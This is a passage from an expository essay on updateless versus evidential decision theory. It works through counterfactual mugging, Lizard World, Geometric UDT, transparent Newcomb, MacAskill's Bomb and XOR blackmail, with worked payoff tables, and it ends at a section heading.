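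If an agent can't compute the digit and has to write a program to play in its place, it only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. The program will have all the computing power it needs. Choosing "pay" is a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. At even odds that bet is worth $45, so the agent writes a program that pays. If the digit is even, the program will pay despite having a proof that it could never have won. To the program, Slepnev observes, this is like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

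An updateless agent is supposed to pay without such preparations, so it seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a distribution over mathematical statements that it keeps using after proving some of them and refuting others. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) illustrates the tension with two agents. A "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit should agree to pay. A "smart" agent that can compute it seems to have every reason to refuse, yet the stupid agent would design the smart one to pay if asked to design it.

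*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Wei Dai, 2012) had described a case with higher stakes. An agent that wants only paperclips finds itself in charge of a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Omega explains that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that if it had been even, a staple-lover would have been in charge of a universe that could yield either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. The agent confirms that the digit is odd. Then the staple-lover arrives and asks for the universe, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before anyone knew the digit. The staple-lover is right that the agent would have agreed, since at even odds the swap was worth half of 10²⁰ paperclips and keeping control was worth half of 10¹⁰. But honouring that agreement now would leave the agent with no paperclips.

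One reader thought that the agent should hand over the universe because, if reality is large enough, other paperclip-lovers and staple-lovers are playing the same game with the roles reversed, and cooperating is evidence that they will cooperate too. This argument doesn't depend on pi. It may be right, but it doesn't apply to Slepnev's version with a single agent and a single digit.

Another objection is that the logical version may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor must work out what the agent would do after verifying that it is even, which no correct verification could show. The predictor could feed the agent a false "even", which would make the problem an ordinary one about inputs. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested comparing proof lengths instead. If the digit is odd, then "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are both trivially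 true, but one may have a much shorter proof, and the predictor could go by that one. This method fails if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, since both statements then follow almost at once. A possible defence is that a fact with so short a proof is a bad substitute for a coin, because no agent would ever have been unsure enough of it to want the bet.

For the evidential rules, the value of paying depends on when the agent fixes its prior. If it does so before computing the digit, p(even) is one half and paying is worth $45. If it computes the digit first, p(even) is 1 and paying is worth −$10. An agent that fixes its prior early can take more bets of this kind, but an agent that has barely begun to think about mathematics has nearly arbitrary opinions about it, as Demski and colleagues point out for agents that use logical induction.

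### The same coin every week

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) tries to weaken the reader's confidence by repeating the request for payment. The predictor returns every week, forever, and asks again, explaining that it is using the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent every week instead. Demski uses Nesov's sums of $100 and $10,000 and assumes that the agent can afford the payments and values each dollar equally.

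An updateless agent never stops paying, because "always pay" compares with "never pay" just as "pay" compared with "refuse" in the single case, but with larger sums. Over 50 years the agent hands over $260,000 for the sake of $26 million that it would have received in a world that didn't happen.

With a fresh coin each week, an agent with a policy of paying would almost certainly end up richer in the long run, and it could watch that happen. With a single coin, every later week repeats the first loss, so the losses never average out. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by about the hundredth week, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi. Dai, however, thinks the updateless answer is fine here, and Demski has since conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already shared the worry.

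### Lizard worlds

A more troubling case concerns the other assumption, that nothing else in the prior depends on whether the agent pays. One reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", a predictor that rewards agents who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, and No-mega pays $100. A policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth 100q, so the agent should pay only if q is below 9/29, or about 31%.

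An updateless agent ranks policies by the prior, which still includes the possibility of meeting No-mega. The agent therefore can't ignore that possibility, even when it is standing in front of Omega and knows it hasn't met No-mega.

Demski turns this into a general objection with "Lizard World". Suppose that the prior gives even odds to being born on Earth and to being born among lizards, who admire updateful behaviour and richly reward anyone whose policy conforms to it. If the lizards pay L dollars to agents who refuse muggings on Earth, and Lizard World has a probability of q, an updateless agent pays the mugger only when

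45(1 − q) > qL

At even odds, the agent refuses if L is above $45. If the odds against Lizard World are a million to one, L has to be about $45 million, but a hypothetical payoff can be that large. The agent still refuses even if it has spent its whole life on Earth without seeing a lizard give anyone money. An updateful agent would have ruled out Lizard World early on.

The example is deliberately silly. To learn what kind of world it lives in, an agent needs a broad prior, such as the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate. A prior that broad will include worlds where someone rewards almost any given behaviour. Demski objects to the usual claim that an updateless agent "solves" counterfactual mugging. The claim relies on the unstated assumption that the agent has somehow learned that it faces this problem, and that its prior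 contains nothing that would outweigh it.

Some readers reply that for every lizard who rewards refusal, there is probably another who punishes it. A late commenter on Nesov's post had made the same reply to No-mega, proposing a MetaOmega who pays exactly when No-mega wouldn't. Demski grants that the original claim was too strong, but doubts that everything cancels. Demski's weaker claim is that if the prior is broad and nobody designed it for the purpose, such an agent's choices will in many situations depend more on far-fetched alternatives than on what it knows about the world it is in.

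### Dai's reply, and agents that learn late

Dai doesn't think that lizards are a special problem for updatelessness. An ordinary Bayesian could start out convinced that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples. No experience would refute this, so the Bayesian would never eat apples. The fault lies in the prior, and Dai considers it part of philosophy to work out what priors are and what should be in them. They may turn out not to be purely subjective. A good prior would presumably give such gods and lizards very little weight.

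The comparison is imperfect. Belief in the apple god survives the evidence because it makes no predictions about this life, but Lizard World makes predictions that are false on Earth, and the updateless agent still acts on it. An updateless agent therefore needs a better prior than an updateful one, because it can't correct a bad prior by updating. But Dai still seems right on the main point, that no rule for using a prior can settle which prior to use.

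Demski considers letting the agent learn after a delay. Let P₀ be the starting prior and Pₙ be P₀ conditioned on the first n observations. Under Eventual Learning, the agent at time t chooses its policy using Pₙ with n = f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but grows without limit. With a lag of 100 weeks, the agent pays the one-coin mugger for about 100 weeks and then stops. If the predictor tosses a fresh coin each week, the agent keeps paying because the prior it uses has not yet been conditioned on the latest toss. Lizard World stops affecting the agent's choice once the lag has passed.

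Eventual Learning makes the agent dynamically inconsistent, because at the start it would prefer to bind itself to pay in week 101 as well. Demski doesn't propose Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and also considers keeping the updateless rule while restricting the prior so that distant possibilities can't go on mattering forever. But such a prior is mistaken unless the world really fits that restriction.

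### Open-minded updatelessness

Another approach lets the agent revise its prior only when it thinks of a possibility it had never conceived of. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which real agents can't do. Macé, Clifton and Kollin address this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). When their agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have held at the outset had it been aware of that possibility, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. The agent doesn't revise its prior when it sees a coin land heads, because it had always known that this might happen.

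Their example is a game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly, swerves if that policy is never to swerve, and drives on otherwise. She loses nothing if the other driver swerves, 1 if she swerves after the other drives on, and 10 if they crash. Against such a driver she should never swerve. But some drivers are crazy and drive on whatever her policy is. If the other driver is crazy with probability c, never swerving has expected utility −10c and swerving when the other drives on has expected utility −1, so she should choose the second policy if c is above 1/10.

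Suppose Alice thinks of crazy drivers only when she sees the other car keep coming. If her revised prior puts c above 1/10, she swerves. A sane driver who foresees this will drive on to make her think of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer following the best policy. Their proposal leaves open how to set the revised prior, and it doesn't remove lizards from the prior of an agent that had thought of them all along.

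Demski's 2024 version goes further. It fits the aim, described in LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), of allowing some changes in probability without fully updating. People are unsure which prior they would endorse on reflection. If they had narrowed it down to two candidates and built an AI, they would want the AI to find out which was right rather than stay updateless about the question forever. Demski thinks people should treat their own priors the same way.

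### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a definite rule. Its motivating example is an AI that gives even odds to humans valuing rainbows or puppies and will soon be able to find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to rainbow-lovers, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to puppy-lovers. If people care only about the world they are in, the best policy is to find out what they value and make it, which has an expected value of 95. An updateless agent will therefore learn what humans value without any special rule telling it to.

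The trouble comes from "nosy neighbours", values that also cover what happens in worlds where people value something else:

| Policy | Worth to rainbow-lovers | Worth to puppy-lovers | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

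Now the updateless agent makes rainbows even after learning that people love puppies. Demski's remedy treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The fallback is whatever an updateful agent would do. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback, the agent picks the one that maximises the product, over all hypotheses H, of

E[u | H, my policy is π] − E[u | H, my policy is the fallback]

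In the table, the fallback is to make whatever people value. The agent keeps to it because no other policy helps one side without hurting the other. This amounts to replacing the "honest" prior with a "fair" one. Giving rainbows a weight of 9/19 and puppies 10/19 makes all four policies tie.

One critic answered that if both sets of values are indifferent to which world they apply in, the agent should make rainbows everywhere, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that the even odds represent ignorance about what people truly value, and that the bargained policy comes close to serving those values, whichever they are. Demski sees the central question as whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility, or may choose what it knows to be better by its true values without knowing which values those are. The bargaining rule also has an acknowledged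 technical flaw. If two hypotheses about what people value are exactly opposed, no policy can be better under both, so the product is never above zero and the rule can't favour even a policy that is better under every other hypothesis.

How the rule handles counterfactual mugging depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the fallback gives each nothing, paying would cost heads $10, and the agent refuses. If the fair coin is part of a single hypothesis, paying gains that hypothesis $45 in expectation, and the agent pays. Lizard World is also a problem for the rule. The fallback protects Earth from lizards who reward foolish behaviour on Earth. But lizards who reward updateful behaviour already get all they want from the fallback and would lose from any deal in which the agent pays the mugger.

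### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, doubts that any rule can give an agent the full benefits of both learning and commitment. An agent that learns a fact can put it to use, but once its choices depend on the fact, it can no longer coordinate with the versions of itself that would have learned the opposite, and it loses the gains that paying the mugger was meant to secure. The agent therefore has to decide in advance which facts to respond to, using only the beliefs it has at the time. If it learned everything first, its decision about which facts to use would itself depend on what it had learned.

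Demski answered that an agent facing many muggings could pay some and refuse others, and so get part of each benefit. For example, in an earlier sketch, an agent with $500 faces five muggings that all depend on one coin toss, at Nesov's stakes, and maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches. It pays twice, which leaves it with $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other. Soto doesn't dispute that an agent can divide its choices this way, but points out that it still has to give up one benefit for the other in each mugging. Soto would rather study which facts are usually safe to learn in the actual world than look for a rule that works in every possible world.

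## Transparent Newcomb and observations that the agent's own policy rules out

An agent's policy can affect what the agent observes, as the hitchhiker's did. It can even guarantee that the agent never makes some observation. The agent still needs a response to that observation, because the predictor may act on its prediction of that response. The simplest example is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

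### Two versions of the problem

As before, the small box holds $1,000 and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent sees what is in both boxes, then takes both or only the large one. It might choose differently depending on whether the large box is full or empty, so a complete statement of the problem has to specify which of these two choices the predictor forecasts.

In the full-box version, the predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. Yudkowsky and Soares use this version, which they credit to Gary Drescher (2006). In the empty-box version, the predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty. With two possible observations and two responses to each, the agent has four policies. If the predictor never errs, they pay as follows:

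| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Full-box version | Empty-box version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the full-box version, the two policies that leave the small box on full tie for best. An agent with either policy is sure to find the large box full, so it makes no difference what it would have done with an empty one. But suppose the predictor errs with probability ε. Then an agent that would leave the small box on full finds the large one empty with probability ε, and at that point it may as well have the $1,000:

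E[u | leave on full, take both on empty] − E[u | leave on full, leave on empty] = 1,000ε

Any error rate above zero therefore breaks the tie in favour of taking both boxes on empty.

The best policy in the empty-box version looks perverse. The agent takes both boxes when the large one is full, and when the large one is empty it walks away with nothing, leaving $1,000 behind. But its willingness to do that is what gets the large box filled. Once the box is full, nothing further depends on how the agent responds, so it takes the extra $1,000 as well. A predictor that errs 1% of the time makes the policy slightly less attractive, because one agent in a hundred really does go home with nothing:

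| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Full-box version, 1% error | Empty-box version, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

As in the original Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. In both versions, the best policy beats always taking both boxes as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

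### Conditioning on the contents of the box

An updateful evidential agent conditions on what it sees in the boxes and then compares its acts. If the large box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and leaving the small one is worth $1,000,000. If the large box is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and leaving the small one is worth nothing. So the agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, in either version, and its expected payoff with a 1% error rate is $11,000. In the original problem, where it couldn't see the contents, its expected payoff was $990,000.

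Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the full-box version is the hitchhiker's problem in another setting. Both the driver and the predictor provide something worth $1,000,000 if the agent would give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the money left behind stands out in the box problem and death in the desert stands out in the hitchhiker's, or that keeping the driver's money feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They put little faith in intuitions that change with the wording.

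With a perfect predictor, the updateful calculation divides by zero. In the full-box version, an agent that would take both boxes upon seeing a full box never sees one. "The box is full and I take both" therefore has probability zero, and E[u | full, take both] is undefined. In the empty-box version, E[u | empty, leave the small box] is undefined. The other three expectations in each version are well defined, provided the prior gives every policy nonzero probability.

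Under Yudkowsky and Soares's convention, the agent skips any act with probability zero. In the full-box version, the only act left on seeing a full box is to leave the small box, so the agent gets $1,000,000. In the empty-box version, the only act left on seeing an empty box is to take both, so the agent gets $1,000. The convention is worth $999,000 to the agent in the full-box version and nothing in the empty-box version, and the $999,000 disappears if the predictor has any chance of error.

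Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, sees no reason to skip acts that have probability zero. Many writers have argued that probabilities conditional on such acts can still exist. On that view, an agent who sees that the box is full can add up the money in the two boxes, get $1,001,000, and take both.

The whole-policy rule avoids this difficulty because the agent never conditions on the contents of the box. The rule only requires each of the four policies to have a probability above zero.

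### Seeing what cannot happen

Suppose an agent in the empty-box version has the best policy and faces a perfect predictor. Its policy is to leave $1,000 beside an empty box, but it will never see an empty box. It is not obvious what this part of the policy means, or how an agent that is still deciding should understand an empty box in front of it.

One possibility is that the problem is badly posed, as it is in a common version where the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to leave the small one, without specifying what the agent will have seen. Consider an agent that takes both boxes if the large one is full and leaves the small one if the large one is empty. It takes both if the predictor fills the box and leaves the small one if the predictor doesn't, so no predictor can forecast its choice correctly. An agent with the opposite responses makes either forecast correct,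 so the problem doesn't determine whether it will find the box full or empty. The full-box and empty-box versions avoid both problems because the predictor forecasts the agent's response to one specified observation, so every policy leads to a definite outcome. An opening such as "you see that the large box is empty" can still be inconsistent if it is addressed to an agent whose policy ensures that the box is full.

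Another possibility is that the situation is unreal. A policy includes responses to inputs that the agent will never receive, just as a pocket calculator has an answer to sums nobody will ever type in. "Seeing an empty box" is part of the predictor's calculation of how the agent would respond to one. A reader quoted to Schwarz a defender of this view, who held that an agent's own decision settles whether the agent is real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He is right, but the updateless rules don't depend on the claim he rejects. They assign a value to having a certain response, and the agent has that response whether or not the situation ever arises.

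A third possibility is that the observation is real but happens to someone else. If the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent and showing the copy a box, then an agent looking at a box may be the copy. This can give even an updateful agent a reason to leave the small box, provided it cares about how much money the real agent gets. Take the full-box version, and let s be the probability that the agent gives to being the copy. If it is the copy, leaving the small box causes the predictor to fill the real large box, which gains the real agent at least $999,000. If it is the real agent, leaving the small box costs $1,000. So even a causal agent leaves the small box when

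999,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

that is, when s is above one in a thousand.

For an updateful evidential agent, the possibility of being a copy also removes the division by zero. A copy can see a full box and take both, so seeing a full box and taking both has a probability above zero even with a perfect predictor. An agent that does this must be the copy, and the real agent then finds the large box empty and gets at most $1,000. If the agent leaves the small box, the real agent gets $1,000,000.

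This argument depends on how the predictor works. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), William MacAskill lists methods that involve no copy. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or by how the agent chose in the past. One reader of the essay suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious, but a predictor that only knows someone's nationality has no such model. Under the updateless rules, the agent doesn't need to suspect that it is a copy, because the figures in the tables depend only on how often the forecast matches the policy.

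### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Nate Soares argues for taking impossible situations seriously in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He defends functional decision theory (FDT), under which the agent supposes that the output of its decision procedure changes wherever anything runs or models that procedure.

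The correspondent suspected that problems with perfect predictors are often self-contradictory, so it doesn't matter what a theory recommends in them. Soares replied that every decision involves contradictions of this kind. A deterministic agent will perform only one of the acts it considers. Given a full enough description of the agent and its surroundings, the other acts are inconsistent with the facts, but the agent has to think about them to choose. Programmers write a program that compares acts and outputs the best one precisely so that outputting a worse one would be contradictory. Likewise, they write tax software so that the only consistent thing for the computer to do is the user's tax return.

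A predictor trying to find out what an agent would do doesn't yet know which situations are consistent, so it has to imagine the agent in some that will turn out not to be. In the empty-box version, it imagines the agent looking at an empty large box. If the agent would leave the small box on seeing it, then an empty box and a correct forecast can't both occur, so the predictor fills the box. The agent never has to carry out its response. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." Ben Levinstein, who wrote a paper on FDT with Soares, compares this to the familiar game-theory method of working out what players would do at the last move of a game even if rational players would never get that far.

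An agent can also hurt itself by ruling out an observation. In the full-box version, if an agent would take both boxes on seeing the million dollars, the world containing the million is inconsistent, so the agent never sees it.

Soares also uses the idea to argue against evidential decision theory. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital check. We tell the agent that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck it. An evidential agent that believes this calculates that taking the $100 is worth −$900, so it takes the $1, and our statement is true. A causal agent or an FDT agent takes the $100, which makes our statement false. So whether a description of an agent is consistent can depend on the agent's decision rule, and an evidential agent can confirm an unfavorable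 description that the others would have falsified.

As with the smoking gene, becoming updateless doesn't help the evidential agent, because it observes nothing before it chooses. An evidential agent that chooses policies can rule out an empty box because the prior links its policy to the predictor's forecast. If the prior instead links its policy to something harmful, the agent accepts that link too.

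The correspondent conceded that an FDT agent does best when we judge it in advance, but thought that a person who cares about their own life from now on should do whatever is best from now on. Soares answered, in line with his view of commitments, that he doesn't need a commitment. He compares this to keeping a New Year's resolution, where giving in today means his future selves, who reason as he does, will probably give in too. The comparison is imperfect because someone who keeps a resolution can look forward to the benefit, whereas an agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box already has everything its policy could bring it.

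If the predictor can err, a good policy makes bad outcomes unlikely but not impossible. A few agents with the policy will then actually face the bad situation, and will have to take an action that the predictor was only supposed to imagine.

### The Bomb

MacAskill built his best-known objection to FDT on such an agent. It faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She errs with probability 10⁻²⁴. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life but is the only person left in the universe, and no one will ever predict its actions again, so its choice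 can't earn it a reputation or help it in a later problem.

The causal agent and the updateful evidential agent both pay $100 to take Right. According to MacAskill, the FDT agent takes Left and burns. It reasons that if its algorithm outputs "Left", the simulation also took Left and there is almost certainly no bomb.

Whether the updateless evidential rules have the same result depends on something that the story leaves open. As one reader of the essay noticed, MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. Suppose that dying is as bad as losing $10 million. The four policies then have roughly these expected values in dollars:

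| If there is a bomb in Left | If there is no bomb | Simulation sees no bomb | Simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | −10⁻¹⁷ | −10⁻¹⁷ |
| Take Right | Take Left | −10⁻²² | −100 |
| Take Left | Take Right | −10,000,000 | −100 |
| Take Right | Take Right | −100 | −100 |

If the simulation sees no bomb, the problem resembles the full-box version of transparent Newcomb. The agent's response to seeing no bomb determines what the predictor does, and its response to seeing a bomb matters only if the predictor makes a mistake. The best policy is to take Left when it is safe and Right when it isn't. The updateless agent therefore survives, and this version gives no grounds for objecting to its policy.

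If the simulation sees a bomb, the problem resembles the empty-box version. An agent that is willing to take Left when it sees a bomb makes it almost certain that there is no bomb, and saves $100. Under the whole-policy rule, the agent takes Left even when it sees the bomb, unless dying is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what situation it is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks a similar principle could cover near-certainty, so it doesn't help to reply that a careful reasoner is never quite certain. Guaranteed Payoffs rules out taking Left here. It also rules out paying the driver after reaching the city, paying the counterfactual mugger, and leaving the small box when the large one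 is visibly full, so anyone who accepts it must reject updateless choice in those less gruesome cases too.

Schwarz raises a related objection about how to measure success. An agent does better by taking both boxes, whether it sees that the large box is full or empty. FDT agents do better overall only if we also count their tendency to face better problems. Schwarz accepts this as a sensible way for an engineer to compare designs, but he doesn't think it determines which choice is rational. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

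Demski, replying to MacAskill, argued that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a procedure that puts agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole procedure. In Bomb, the story implies that procedure by giving the predictor's error rate. Agents that would take Left save $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. To Demski, objecting that one of these agents burns is like a gambler complaining, after losing, about a bet that had excellent odds.

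MacAskill had doubted that the prior was a sensible standard. He argued that someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should obviously have hummus. Demski agreed that they should, and pointed out that the best policy under the prior is to eat whichever sandwich turns out to taste better. This answers the sandwich example but doesn't settle the disagreement over Bomb, where the best policy differs from the best act for someone looking at the bomb.

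*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) traces much of the criticism of FDT to recommendations like this one. Some of the horror at taking Left probably arises because no one could have good reason to believe the stated error rate. If death is counted as a $10 million loss, taking Left is the better policy only if the predictor's overall chance of error is below about one in 100,000. An updateless agent should therefore take Right if its prior probability that the predictor merely guessed is above about one in 50,000. A real person who saw the bomb would have good reason to doubt the story about the predictor, and a sensible prior would already allow for the story being false.

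The reader who asked what the simulation sees thought one form of the objection does succeed, at least for humans. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb, and the agent cares only about what happens to itself, whichever of the two it is. If it is the simulation, it will stop existing as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is the real agent, taking Left will kill it. It should therefore take Right. An updateless agent can't reason this way because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which don't mark either of the two as "me". Another reader objected that even a selfish agent would want to bind itself to Left before opening its eyes. The first replied that the agent had made no such commitment, and saw no answer to that unless such selfish values are somehow mistaken.

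But the argument for Right assumes that the agent's choice is no evidence about whether it is the real agent or the simulation. An evidential agent would reject this assumption, even if it were selfish and updateful. If agents like it take Left on seeing a bomb, the real one almost never sees a bomb, so an agent that sees one and takes Left is almost certainly the simulation and has almost nothing to fear. If they take Right, both the real agent and the simulation see the bomb, so the agent has an even chance of being the one that pays $100. Taking Right then costs $50 in expectation, and taking Left costs a tiny fraction of a cent. MacAskill's claim that an evidential agent takes Right therefore holds only if the agent is sure that it isn't the simulation.

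## XOR blackmail and policies that are evidence about unrelated facts

In transparent Newcomb, an agent's policy affects both what it sees and how much money it can get. In XOR blackmail, the policy affects what the agent sees but has no influence on the misfortune it worries about. A homeowner has heard a rumour that the house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. The chance that the rumour is true is 1%. A predictor who never errs or lies finds out whether there are termites and forecasts how the owner would respond to a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

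- There are no termites, and the owner would pay $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and the owner would not pay.

The letter explains all this and asks for $1,000. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". Soares and Fallenstein described the first version, about a share-trading AI and a rumoured scandal, and Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the termites. LessWrong's entry calls the problem the *termite dilemma* because Yudkowsky objects that this isn't blackmail in the normal sense. The predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

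### Paying for good news

Under updateful EDT, the owner conditions on having the letter. If the owner pays, the first statement must be the true one, so there are no termites. If the owner refuses, there must be termites:

E[u | letter, pay] = −1,000

E[u | letter, refuse] = −1,000,000

So the owner pays. The whole-policy rule compares the two policies before any letter arrives:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected utility |
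|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter, −1,000,000 | Letter, −1,000 | −10,990 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter, −1,000,000 | No letter, 0 | −10,000 |

Refusing is better by $990, the expected cost of a 99% chance of paying $1,000 for nothing. The single-response rule gives the same answer because the owner has only one choice to make. Both rules condition on the owner's policy rather than on the weaker statement "if the letter comes, I pay", which is also true of a refuser who gets no letter.

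The two kinds of evidential agent disagree because the letter is a common effect of the termites and the owner's policy. Two unrelated things become correlated once we condition on something they both influence. For example, car batteries and fuel pumps fail independently, but a driver whose car won't start and whose battery works has reason to suspect the pump. Similarly, termites and paying are independent under the prior but perfectly correlated among people who have the letter. An updateless owner never conditions on the letter, so it doesn't act on that correlation.

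An updateful owner pays even if the predictor is imperfect. If its forecasts are wrong 10% of the time under either policy, the chance of termites given the letter is about 0.1% if the owner pays and 8.3% if the owner refuses, so paying still looks far better. Even 52% accuracy is enough to make the updateful owner pay. Under the whole-policy rule, termites cost $10,000 in expectation either way and a policy of paying only adds payments, so the owner refuses however accurate the predictor is.

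The updateful agent does worse with Soares and Fallenstein's figures. The chance of a scandal is 0.4%, a scandal would cost the AI $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. A policy of refusing costs $0.6 million in expectation, and a policy of paying costs $100.2 million. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor can extract money from an evidential agent by sending it well-chosen good news.

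### The captive and the red light

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". His example was Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, because cohesive and functional decision theory also favour taking one box, but not to get good news. They offer a case without a predictor instead.

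Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release their captive, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him through two rounds, in each of which he sees a red or green light. The light is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is certain to be red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds. John is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

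If John doesn't pay when he sees a red light, he sees 1.8 red lights on average when the coin lands tails and he is tortured, and 0.2 when it lands heads. When he sees a red light, he is therefore 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, a red light in the first round guarantees another in the second, so the averages rise to 1.89 and 0.29 and his confidence falls to 86.7%. If torture is as bad as losing $1,000,000, this drop is worth about $33,000 to an updateful evidential agent, so John pays his dollar.

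John gains nothing by paying. People who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they see more red lights, so each light is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to add false alarms so that each alarm is less worrying. One-boxers can point out that they end up richer than two-boxers, but the same argument counts against EDT here.

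The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one view, seeing red tells him only that he sees red at least once, so paying doesn't change his confidence. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin that makes one light bright and the other dim, so that no experience occurs twice. The 86.7% figure then holds on all the main views. In another version, they replace the memory loss with a twin who is sure to choose as John does.

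The whole-policy rule gives the right answer. The coin is fair whatever John's policy is, so the chance of torture is one half either way. A policy of paying costs him $1.09 in expectation and gains him nothing. Like the letter, the red light is a common effect of John's policy and the fact he cares about, and an updateless John doesn't condition on it. So the ostrich case is an objection to updateful EDT, but not to choosing policies by conditional expected utility.

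### When the policy itself is evidence

These answers assume that, under the prior, the policy is independent of the termites or the coin. This assumption is easier to make for a fair coin than for termites. An owner who would pay $1,000 because of a letter may also pay for inspections and treated timber. If so, a policy of paying is evidence of a sound house even before any letter arrives.

Write t for the chance of termites given a policy of paying and r for the chance given a policy of refusing. Then

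E[u | pay] = −1,000,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

E[u | refuse] = −1,000,000r

and the owner pays when r − t is greater than (1 − t)/1,000. If t is 1%, the whole-policy agent pays as soon as r is above 1.099%. A difference of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough to reverse the answer.

Suppose half of all owners would pay, and termites infest 0.95% of their houses and 1.05% of the other owners' houses, so the overall rate is still 1%. The policy of paying now has an expected value of −$10,490.50 and the policy of refusing −$10,500, so the updateless evidential owner pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. A causal policy agent would use a 1% chance of termites for both policies, so it would refuse.

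The original version is much less sensitive to small correlations because the demand is large relative to the loss. If payers have a 0.4% chance of scandal, refusers would need a chance of about 67% before the whole-policy agent paid $100 million. The necessary correlation is roughly the payment divided by the loss, so the agent is most easily misled when someone asks for a small payment and mentions a large disaster. A correlation of one part in a thousand would be hard to rule out from experience, and an agent's prior about its own policies may contain many such correlations by accident.

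A policy can be correlated in two ways with a fact it doesn't influence. If the correlation appears only after conditioning on a common effect, as with the letter, an updateless agent doesn't act on it. If the correlation comes from a common cause, such as the owner's carefulness or the smoking gene, it is already present in the prior, so the agent does act on it.

### Conditioning on future acts

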